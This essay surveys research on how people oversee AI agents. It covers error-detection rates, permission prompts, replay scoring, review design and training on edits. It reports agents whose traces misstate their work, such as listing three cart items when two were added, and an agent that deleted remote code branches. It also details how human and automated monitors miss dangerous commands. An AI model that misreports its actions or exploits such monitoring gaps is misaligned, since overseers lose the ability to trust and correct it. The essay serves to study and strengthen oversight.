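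In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks and could edit its plan, take over the browser or ask it to try again. The result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which matters because residents can get a different price. In the failed pizza order, the participant read the trace, which listed three added items, and believed it, although the cart contained two.

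In the second study, the researchers summarised finished runs in three ways and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. They recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

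The participants' reasons are more informative than these scores. Six of the twelve defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow logical steps and still read the wrong line of a price list, and a summary of the steps won't show that mistake.

The third study tested a new display that combined the checklist with the full trace. The display marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and listed the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

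| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The middle two rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. They show that the new display didn't help people catch more errors, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The check marks may explain the higher confidence. The researchers filled them in from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark beside that requirement.

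Twelve people are enough to show that a kind of mistake happens and how people explain it, but too few to estimate how common it is. Catching 13 of 24 errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 35% to 72%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person made several judgements. The time saving could also be due to chance, since its 95% interval includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

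### How developers check an agent's work

Software developers have more practice at reviewing agents' work than almost anyone, and they use similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. Several developers assumed the agent had followed its plan, and reviewed the plan instead of the code. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Developers also skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge its work. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

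The first shortcut can fail, as in the Japan trip, where the agent had a perfect plan but then chose the wrong itinerary. Tests are better evidence because they check what the code does, though they cover only what their author thought of. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Some of the developers recognised this and insisted that people review the tests.

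The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks, so there was little to watch, and some had found that redirecting an agent didn't help once it had gone off course. One developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. A log that only pairs each proposal with its edited version would miss this kind of correction, because the correction is in the next set of instructions.

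Dhanorkar and colleagues collected developers' accounts of their habits but didn't measure how many errors got through. Some developers were much stricter than others. One reported reading and approving every line, because their colleagues would rely on an exact understanding of the code.

### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval.

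Like edit rates, these figures don't measure how well people review. People may reject plans more often because they examine them more carefully, but a plan also contains many choices, so there is more to disagree with. A user may also reject a sound plan because they have thought of something to add.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless, because only the displayed text had changed. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

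An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so in this test, having a person review the commands the check let through would have added very little. The check's misses and the testers' misses can't be treated as independent, just as they can't be for two reviewers who see the same draft.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, since they knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own code. The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between people, because those who click quickly probably get through more prompts. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

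People can supervise an agent without approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

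That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user spotted a mistake. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Counting every interruption as a caught error would therefore be a mistake, as would assuming that every edit was needed.

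### Scoring a changed action by replaying the run

None of these counts measures whether changing an action helped. For a single payment, someone can check the proposed and final amounts against the invoice. But the effect of changing an action in the middle of a long task depends on what the agent does next, and the agent might have corrected its own mistake anyway.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure the effect by running the rest of the task again. They use a simulated online shop in which agents handle refunds, stock and customer emails. The software restores the shop to its exact state just before the chosen step, carries out the changed action, and lets the same agent continue on its own. It does this five times. Then it does the same with the agent's original action, also five times. A program checks whether each run ends with the right refunds, stock and messages. The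 score is

effect of the change = success rate with the changed action − success rate with the original action.

The second term acts as a placebo, because an agent's behavior varies from run to run and it may succeed after a restart alone. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, someone who suggested useless changes would have seemed to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

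In one failed run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was either incomplete or not sent properly. Canale and Soulis asked 13 AI models to find the mistake and replace one action.

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up a particular order first (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
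| Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The last change was a harmful edit. The refund had been fine, and if the agent had started again from that point, it would often have finished the task correctly. Five replays each way is a small sample for judging a single change, so a difference between none and three could well be luck. Averaging the scores over many runs makes them more reliable.

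Canale and Soulis also tested AI supervisors that watched runs in progress. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one of them, but had no information about how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, intervened in all 62 runs that were heading for failure and in only three of the 25 heading for success. It could evidently tell bad runs from good ones, but its changes raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 percentage points. When it saw the same runs afterward, with the information that they had failed, its corrections raised the rate by 45 points.

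This may be because its live interventions often came early and made the agent look something up, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, raised the success rate by about 45 points in both roles, so this gap doesn't affect every supervisor. The result comes from one simulated shop and relatively weak agents, and it may not hold for human supervisors. Still, it is a clear case of a supervisor detecting problems without reliably repairing them.

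A firm could score its clerks' edits in the same way. Suppose a clerk adds a check for earlier payments to an agent's plan. If the agent pays correctly in 18 of 20 replays with the extra step and 12 of 20 without it, the edit scores about 30 percentage points. An optional edit would score close to zero, and a harmful one below zero. The firm would need a copy of its systems that it can reset and a reliable way to recognise a correct result. Replay works badly when other people are involved, because a supplier who has already answered an email can't answer a different version of it under the same conditions.

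### What carries over from editing text

People who review agents' work make much the same mistakes as post-editors and forecasters. The detection rates from those fields are harder to apply to agents, because errors survive differently when people edit actions than when they edit text.

A translator can usually correct a sentence before publication, and often afterwards, but some of an agent's actions can't be undone. Anthropic's internal records include an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are versions of a project's code on a shared server. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, again relying on Claude's classification. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions would take about two irreversible ones. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors could still do a poor job if the missed 10% includes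 those two. For reversible actions, the experience with text is a better guide, since someone can still fix a missed error.

Actions also depend on each other more than sentences do. A post-editor can correct one sentence without changing the next, but when a clerk changes the third step of an agent's task, the agent may do something different at the fourth, so everything after the edit is a new proposal. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had this problem with code. Whenever they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to review all of its work again, because it might have changed other parts too.

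Correcting a plan, unlike correcting a sentence, doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the agent still has to carry the plan out. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of 717 cases even though the plan it followed was perfect. Better agents should fail less often when carrying out plans, but a firm that judges edits only by how the plan reads will still miss the failures that remain.

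The reviewer may also have no source text or invoice to check against. The person who ordered the pizza had the agent's trace, which was wrong, and would have had to look at the cart to catch the error. For the aquarium passes, the agent couldn't find the price it needed, so reviewers had to search for it themselves or accept the estimate. Sometimes the goal is unsettled too. Participants in the same study added requirements after seeing the first results, and one noticed that a recipe was missing from the list but considered five out of six good enough. Before counting such a case as a missed error, an analyst has to know what the user wanted at the time.

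## Arranging review so that errors are caught

The people who missed agents' errors in these experiments used a display and followed an order of steps that the designers had chosen. A firm can change both, starting by deciding which proposals a person sees.

### Which proposals need a person

For a single proposal, the value of a review depends on how likely the proposal is to be wrong, how much a mistake would cost and how well the reviewer would deal with it:

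value of review = p·r·L − (1 − p)·h·M − t.

Here p is the chance that the proposal is flawed, r is the chance that the reviewer repairs a flaw, and L is the loss if the flaw takes effect. h is the chance that the reviewer damages a sound proposal, M is the loss from that damage, and t is the value of the reviewer's time.

Suppose a reviewer repairs half of all flaws and damages 1% of sound proposals. A routine email to a customer has a 2% chance of being wrong, a flaw costs €20 and a bad edit costs €10. If reviewing the email takes 50 cents' worth of time, the firm loses about 40 cents on average by doing it. A change to a supplier's bank details may be wrong only 1% of the time, but a wrong one could send €5,000 to a stranger. Even if a bad edit costs €50 and the review costs €2, the firm gains about €22.50 on average by checking the change.

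A firm can also have people review the proposals the AI is least confident about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such items. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and 61% of people adopted the wrong suggestion. So sending people these items does little to catch errors if they see the model's answer. Reviewers also don't see the mistakes the AI is confident about, so the firm still needs to recheck a random sample of the other proposals.

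### Whether to ask for the reviewer's own answer first

Answering before seeing the draft should weaken anchoring, because it gives the reviewer something to compare the draft with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), an early test of this idea, analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, people saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Researchers call these latter designs cognitive forcing, because they interrupt quick acceptance.

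When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time under the forcing designs and 64% of the time when the suggestion appeared at once. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it, but people who had no AI chose it 49% of the time. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the benefit may come from any kind of delay. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance.

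Later evidence on wrong advice is weaker. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases and a second-best or wrong one in the rest. In the first experiment, when no timer was showing, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 65 seconds per case, compared with 48 for those who saw it from the start. They followed poor advice less often (37% of the time, compared with 51%), but were about equally accurate overall, presumably because they also ignored some good advice. A second experiment, with 316 people, found no significant difference in time, accuracy or reliance without time pressure.

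A newer result looks stronger but is weak evidence about catching errors, because the AI's advice was always correct. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known logic puzzles. People scored 33% alone, 49% with ChatGPT available from the start and 67% when they could answer first and then consult it. Those who answered first asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions, which shows that trying a problem first can make people more willing to seek good advice. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, where some advice was wrong, answering first gave the radiologists little protection.

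A firm can limit the extra work by asking the reviewer for only part of the answer. A clerk could type the amount from the printer's invoice before the software shows the agent's figure, which takes a few seconds and would expose the swap of €1,480 for €1,840. This check wouldn't reveal that the firm had already paid the invoice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers didn't show the same signs of overreliance, which gives this approach some support.

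### Whether to mark doubtful passages

Software can also mark the parts of a draft that are most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Three translators for each language first corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, and the researchers marked the words that at least two of the three had changed. Another 24 translators did the main editing, and the remaining 12 judged the results.

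Each of the 24 editors worked with one of four displays: one with no marks, one with the marks based on earlier translators' changes, one with marks from a system trained to detect translation errors, and one with marks on words where the translation model's uncertainty was high. The researchers inserted 13 critical errors, such as a missing negation or a wrong number. The last two columns count the major errors that judges found in a sample of the edited texts.

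| Marks shown | Inserted errors marked | Inserted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained error detector | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Sarti and colleagues report that editors with marks corrected 16–20 percentage points more of the inserted errors. The rate rose from 44% to between 60% and 63%, a relative increase of about two-fifths.

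The position of the marks doesn't fully explain the gain. The uncertainty marks covered every inserted error and the trained detector's marks covered only 62%, but editors corrected 60% of the errors with either. Perhaps marks of any kind made them more careful. Marks can also make unmarked text look safe. The trained detector missed one inserted addition, and only three of the six editors using it corrected that error. All six editors without marks corrected it. With six editors per display, both patterns could be chance. The marks also didn't reliably reduce ordinary errors. Italian editors with uncertainty marks left more than twice as many major errors as those without marks.

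Most translators said the marks hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one described the marks as "more of an eye distraction". People can't judge this well, since they can't know which errors they would have missed. But the translators had reason to doubt that the marks saved time, because no display made editors consistently faster.

### Separating real errors from suggestion

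If an editor changes a marked word, the word may have been wrong, or the mark may have prompted a needless change. To separate these possibilities, Sarti and colleagues checked, for each set of marks, how often translators who had seen no marks changed the same passages. If those translators had often changed them too, the marks had identified real problems.

The table shows this for the trained detector. The figures for unmarked text follow from the ratios that the researchers report.

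| Editors | Marked text changed | Unmarked text changed |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, saw the marks | 28% | 14% |
| Italian, saw no marks | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, saw the marks | 24% | 7% |
| Dutch, saw no marks | 28% | 12% |

The marked text was in fact more likely to need changes. Translators who had not seen the marks changed it 3.5 times as often as unmarked text in Italian and 2.3 times as often in Dutch. For marks placed at random, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.2.

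Italian editors who saw marks changed far more of both the marked and unmarked text than Italian editors who didn't. Dutch editors who saw marks changed the marked text about as often as they would have anyway, but changed less of the unmarked text. The researchers suggest that culture may play a role. However, only three editors in each language worked without marks, and the Italians among them changed 5% of the text, against 14% for the Dutch. A few people's editing habits could therefore account for much of the difference between the languages. A firm that adds marks should compare its own reviewers with and without them, and look separately at errors in unmarked text.

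### What to show beside the draft

An AI's explanation can make a wrong proposal more convincing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested this on tutoring decisions. Written reasoning made people rely more on wrong AI suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no clear effect. Experience helped only a little. When the AI gave only its answer, tutors relied on it wrongly 66% of the time and online participants 76%.

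The checklist display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested on agents had a similar weakness because it drew on the agent's own record. The heatmaps in the mammography experiment seem to have helped, perhaps because radiologists could compare them with the image. A reviewer needs evidence that could contradict the agent. For a payment, this is the invoice and payment history, shown next to the proposed amount, and for an order, it is the actual cart. A fixed list of what the proposal should contain might help reviewers catch omissions, if someone other than the agent fills it in.

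### What an edit button changes

People accept a system more readily if they can change its output, even if they can't change it much. In the first of three studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people predicted how well students had done on a maths test. They knew that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using the model as it stood and relying only on their own predictions. Others could use the model and adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, or change 10 of its 20 predictions. (A fourth group could use the model however they liked.)

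People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could adjust it. In the second study, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, so people seem to have wanted some control but not a lot. In the third, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied and more likely to think it superior.

Adding an edit button to an agent can therefore lead more people to adopt it and approve its work, even though they check no more than before. The button removes one reason for refusing to use the agent, the worry that nobody could stop its mistakes. Being able to intervene reassures people even if they never open the invoice or change anything.

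*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust the recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the algorithm's recommendations were least accurate, and the final decisions became less accurate.

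In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people who could adjust the model's predictions performed better, probably because more of them used the model instead of their own, worse predictions. A firm that already relies on an agent cannot improve in this way.

### How many items per hour

At the speeds in the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, a person could handle 75 cases an hour when shown the advice at once, or 55 when answering first. In the second experiment, some people saw a timer that allowed about a minute per case. This pressure led people who saw the advice first to follow more of the poor advice, and significantly more than people who answered first. Answering first may therefore help most when reviewers are in a hurry, but managers are least likely to allow the extra seconds then. Overall accuracy was still similar, so the evidence for taking the extra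 time is strongest where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong objection.

Checking an agent's work can take longer than solving a puzzle. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who caught an agent's error took about four minutes on average. A quota of 60 such tasks an hour would allow one minute for each, which would make most of those catches impossible. Reviewers may also miss more in long sessions, since the testers Anthropic hired caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

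The tasks differ too much to set a general quota from these figures. A firm can find its own quota by setting different ones on randomly chosen days and comparing how many seeded errors its reviewers catch.

### When to add a second reviewer

A second reviewer prevents a loss only if the proposal is flawed, the first reviewer misses the flaw and the second catches it. On average, then,

loss prevented = p × (1 − d) × d₂ × L,

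where d is the first reviewer's detection rate and d₂ is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches. Suppose 4% of payments are flawed, the first reviewer catches 70% of the flaws, and the second catches half of the rest. If a flaw costs €2,000, the second review saves €12 per payment. Three minutes of a clerk's time at €40 an hour costs €2, so the review pays for itself. If a flaw costs €100, it saves 60 cents and doesn't.

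d₂ probably differs from d, because the errors that remain after the first review are the harder ones. The second-round reviewers in the translation experiment by Zouhar and colleagues also changed little in texts they may have expected to be clean. The second reviewer should therefore start from the source documents rather than the first reviewer's version.

### Friction, rotation and skill practice

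The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skills that oversight requires. It recommends that developers add steps that make reviewers think before they approve. It also recommends that employers enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted work, and have them regularly do the job without AI. The paper suggests tracking review times and planting errors for reviewers to catch, but warns that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

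The closest test of adding friction to the review of agents' plans is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a flawed plan. Before giving their final feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

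In a study by Ghosh and colleagues, reviewers who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who answered "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from reviewers who had no extra questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group without questions. They recommend the assumptions exercise, but their results don't show that it is better than giving reviewers no extra questions.

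Other proposals have more or less support from work with agents:

| Proposal | Tests on agents |
|---|---|
| Record your own answer first | The tests above used meals, puzzles and medical images |
| Answer questions about a plan | No clear benefit in the study by Ghosh and colleagues |
| Confirm actions before they run | Helped with one of the six tasks in the experiment by He and colleagues, without raising overall success significantly |
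| Run automated checks first | Blocked most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test |
| Plant errors | Anthropic measured detection this way, but not whether planting errors improves it |
| Breaks, rotation and skill practice | Support comes mainly from other kinds of automated work |

Mitchell and colleagues cite 1996 research on monitoring automated systems in support of rotation. Rotation and practice are still reasonable precautions, because an agent's reviewer also has to stay alert while little goes wrong. Practice is useful regardless of that research, because work people do without a draft gives the firm the unaided answers it needs to measure anchoring.

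### A review plan for 1,000 actions a day

Suppose a firm's agents take 1,000 actions a day and four employees share the reviewing. For the table, assume that an automated check flags four of the six flawed emails and small refunds, that reviewers repair three-quarters of the flaws they are shown, and that a second reviewer repairs half of those the first one misses. All the numbers are illustrative, and the firm would replace them with its own.

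| Actions | Per day | Review | Minutes | Flawed | Flaws that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups, labels, internal notes | 700 | Automated check; a person rechecks a random 35 afterwards (1 minute each) | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Customer emails, refunds up to €100 | 200 | A person reviews the 40 that the automated check flags, and rechecks a random 20 others afterwards (2 minutes each) | 120 | 6 | 3 |
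| Larger refunds, payments to known suppliers | 80 | One person reviews each, typing the payee and amount from the documents first (3 minutes) | 240 | 4 | 1 |
| New bank details, deletions | 20 | Two people review each separately (5 minutes per person) | 200 | 1 | 0.1 |

About 11 of the day's 18 flaws take effect, but seven of them are in actions that are easy to undo. A flawed change to bank details or a wrong deletion takes effect about once every eight working days. The assumed repair rate may be too high. If reviewers repaired only half of the flaws they saw, two flawed payments or larger refunds would take effect each day instead of one.

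The firm also has to check the reviewers. Each day it plants four errors among the 80 payments and larger refunds and one among the 20 riskiest actions. Reviewing these takes 22 minutes. A colleague checks the payments that reviewers edit, about five a day (15 minutes), because if reviewers damage 1% of sound proposals, they would otherwise spoil about one a day. Someone other than the original reviewer rechecks ten approved payments against the documents (40 minutes). Each employee also prepares one payment a day from the invoice alone (24 minutes in total).

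The whole plan takes 696 minutes, or 11.6 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 actions for two minutes each would take 33 hours. Under the plan, each employee reviews for just under three hours a day, in four blocks of about 45 minutes with other work in between.

In a month of 20 working days, the reviewers see 80 seeded errors among the payments and larger refunds. If they catch 60, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 83%. Each reviewer sees only 20 seeded errors a month, so it would take about five months to gather the 100 or so that airports needed for a rough comparison of individual screeners.

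If the detection rate is lower in the last block of the day, the firm should shorten the blocks or move some work to the morning. If the random rechecks show that one kind of email is often wrong, a person should review all emails of that kind before they go out. Before the firm stops reviewing a kind of payment, it should recheck enough approved ones to know that few are flawed, instead of relying on a low edit rate.

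## Training a system on edits

Reviewers' edits can also train the agent to stop proposing things they keep changing. Correcting two swapped digits teaches it little, because the next invoice has different digits, but an edit that reflects a lasting preference is more useful. Suppose the printer's invoice for €1,840 arrives on 3 June and is due on 30 June. The agent proposes to pay it at once, and the clerk changes the date to 30 June to keep the money in the account.

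### Three ways to read an edit

A language model gives every possible proposal a probability. Suppose the agent's model gives 60% to paying this invoice on 3 June, 30% to paying it on 30 June and 10% to all other dates combined. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, and a developer can define the loss in three ways.

The simplest is to treat the clerk's version as the answer to imitate, which developers call supervised fine-tuning:

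loss = −log(probability of the final version).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.20 at a probability of 30% and falls to 0.51 if training raises the probability to 60%. The formula doesn't include the draft.

The developer can also treat the edit as a preference, since the clerk evidently liked her version better than the draft. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on such pairs. It compares how much each version's probability has changed since training began:

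loss = −log σ(β × [log(new / old probability of the final version) − log(new / old probability of the draft)]).

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. With β = 1, the loss before training is 0.69, because nothing has changed and the bracket is zero. If the probability of 30 June then rises from 30% to 45% and that of 3 June falls from 60% to 40%, the loss drops to 0.37.

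But the loss also drops to 0.37 if the probability of 30 June *falls* to 20% and that of 3 June falls to 18%. The other dates, which might include some in August, would then share the remaining 62%. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two versions, whether or not the better one becomes more likely.

Finally, the developer can treat edit distance as a cost to reduce. If each changed argument costs 1, the draft cost 1. Assuming the clerk would accept 30 June and change any other date,

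expected cost = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7.

Raising 30 June to 80% would cut this to 0.2. In practice, the developer first trains a second model on the log to predict the cost of any proposal. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning. It produces proposals and adjusts toward those with a lower predicted cost, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This approach uses the least information about the clerk's edits, since it records that 3 June needed one change but not what she changed it to.

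### When each reading works best

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) worked out how well a system can learn from each of the three. In their setting, a developer trains the system on a log of contexts, drafts and edited versions. The system then works with users for a limited number of rounds, and the aim is to keep the total edit distance in those rounds low.

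Their proofs assume that, for any two versions A and B, the odds that a user changes A to B rather than B to A match how much more likely B is than A under ideal behaviour. The proofs for imitation and preferences also assume that the user has at least a minimum chance, γ, of turning any draft into the best answer.

It follows that edited versions are closer to ideal than drafts are, by a predictable amount:

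distance of edited versions from ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance of drafts from ideal.

Distance here is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one pattern of behaviour into the other. Suppose the drafts are 0.5 from ideal. If users jump straight to the best answer 80% of the time, the edited versions are at most 0.1 away. If they do so only 20% of the time, the edited versions can be as far as 0.4 away, and a system that imitates them perfectly will be equally far away. More data reduces the error from having too few examples, but not the distance between the edited versions and the ideal.

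Preference training has no such floor, because it learns from the direction of the edit instead of copying the edited text. A reviewer who makes only half of the needed changes, perhaps because the draft has anchored them, still moves the text in the right direction. How much data preference training needs depends on how well the logged pairs cover the kinds of answer the system might learn to give. Learning from cost has no floor either, and it needs the least data when the best answers are already fairly common among the drafts and the cost follows a simple rule.

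No single reading of the edits always works best, so Misra and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. The "early" combination trains one model on the sum of the imitation and preference losses. The "late" combination trains several models separately and uses the users' edits to choose among them. In each round it picks the model with the lowest score, which is the average amount of editing the model's drafts have needed so far, minus a bonus if the model has rarely been tried. The bonus keeps one unlucky draft from ruling a model out.

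They tested these on summaries and emails, using language models to simulate the users. A strong simulated user edited each draft to satisfy every item on a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points" and "brief", while a weak one addressed only some of them at a time. The training logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails per user. The table shows the edit distance per word of draft in 200 later rounds, always with the strong user.

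| Training | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early combination | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late combination | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation worked well with complete edits and hardly at all with partial ones, as the theory predicts. DPO did equally well with both users on emails, which also fits the theory, but on summaries with the strong user it did worse than no training. One possible reason is that models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition.

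Misra and colleagues favour the late combination because it had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method in each column. But its gap of 0.159 is not really different from the early combination's 0.161, with only three runs each, and the early combination did better in three of the four columns. The late combination also has to use its worse models in some rounds. Combining the readings clearly helped with summaries, and less clearly with emails. They did not test the cost-based method, because the version they analysed was too hard to compute.

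### Post-edits as preferences in translation

Researchers have tested training on human edits in translation. People often find it hard to choose between two translations, since one may be more accurate and the other more fluent. Berger, Exel and colleagues point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) that a post-editor has already made that choice by writing one version to improve on the other. Companies usually publish the post-edit and discard the draft, so a system can only be trained to imitate the post-edit.

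Researchers trained a language model on public collections of post-edited translations, 7,000 from English into German and 9,290 from English into Russian. To train it to prefer the edited version over the faulty draft, they used a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two instead of an ever wider one. They then measured how often the model gave the edited version a higher probability than the draft on test sentences where the two differed.

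| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 59% |
| Imitation | 62% | 57% |
| Preference | 68% | 62% |
| Imitation, then preference | 70% | 63% |

Imitation also made the faulty drafts more likely, although they weren't in the training data. A draft and its post-edit share most of their words, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the other. In Russian, the probability of the drafts rose even more than that of the post-edits. The Russian differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance, but the German gain from preference training over imitation is less likely to be.

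Preference training teaches a model to rank one good translation above another, which doesn't help much if the model rarely produces either. In the Russian translations, the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 100, preference training raised its score only from 85.5 to 89.7, while imitation raised it to 95.3. Imitation followed by preference training gave the best results in both languages, but improved on imitation alone by less than a point.

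Post-edits also go out of date. When a company replaces its translation system, its stored post-edits still resemble the old system's output, and the new system may already translate better than that. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Amazon, where standard DPO on old post-edits left a newer model's quality essentially unchanged in Hindi and Turkish.

Their solution lowers the probability of both the old draft and its post-edit, but lowers the draft's more. It also penalises the model if the model's own original translation becomes less likely, and limits how far its choice of each word can shift. When a language model ran seven quality checks on the passages, the share that passed all seven rose by 14.9 percentage points in Hindi and 4.6 in Turkish. Professional translators who checked 2,000 of the Hindi passages found a similar gain of 13.8 points,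 mostly in style and fluency, though the share that passed on accuracy fell by 3.5 points. The corrections in the old edits were still useful, even though the edited texts were no longer useful as translations to copy.

### Learning from an edit that is only an improvement

The clerk's edit wasn't ideal either. The bank takes two days to transfer money, so a payment sent on 30 June could arrive late, and 28 June would have been better. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) showed that a system can learn from imperfect corrections as long as they improve on the proposal.

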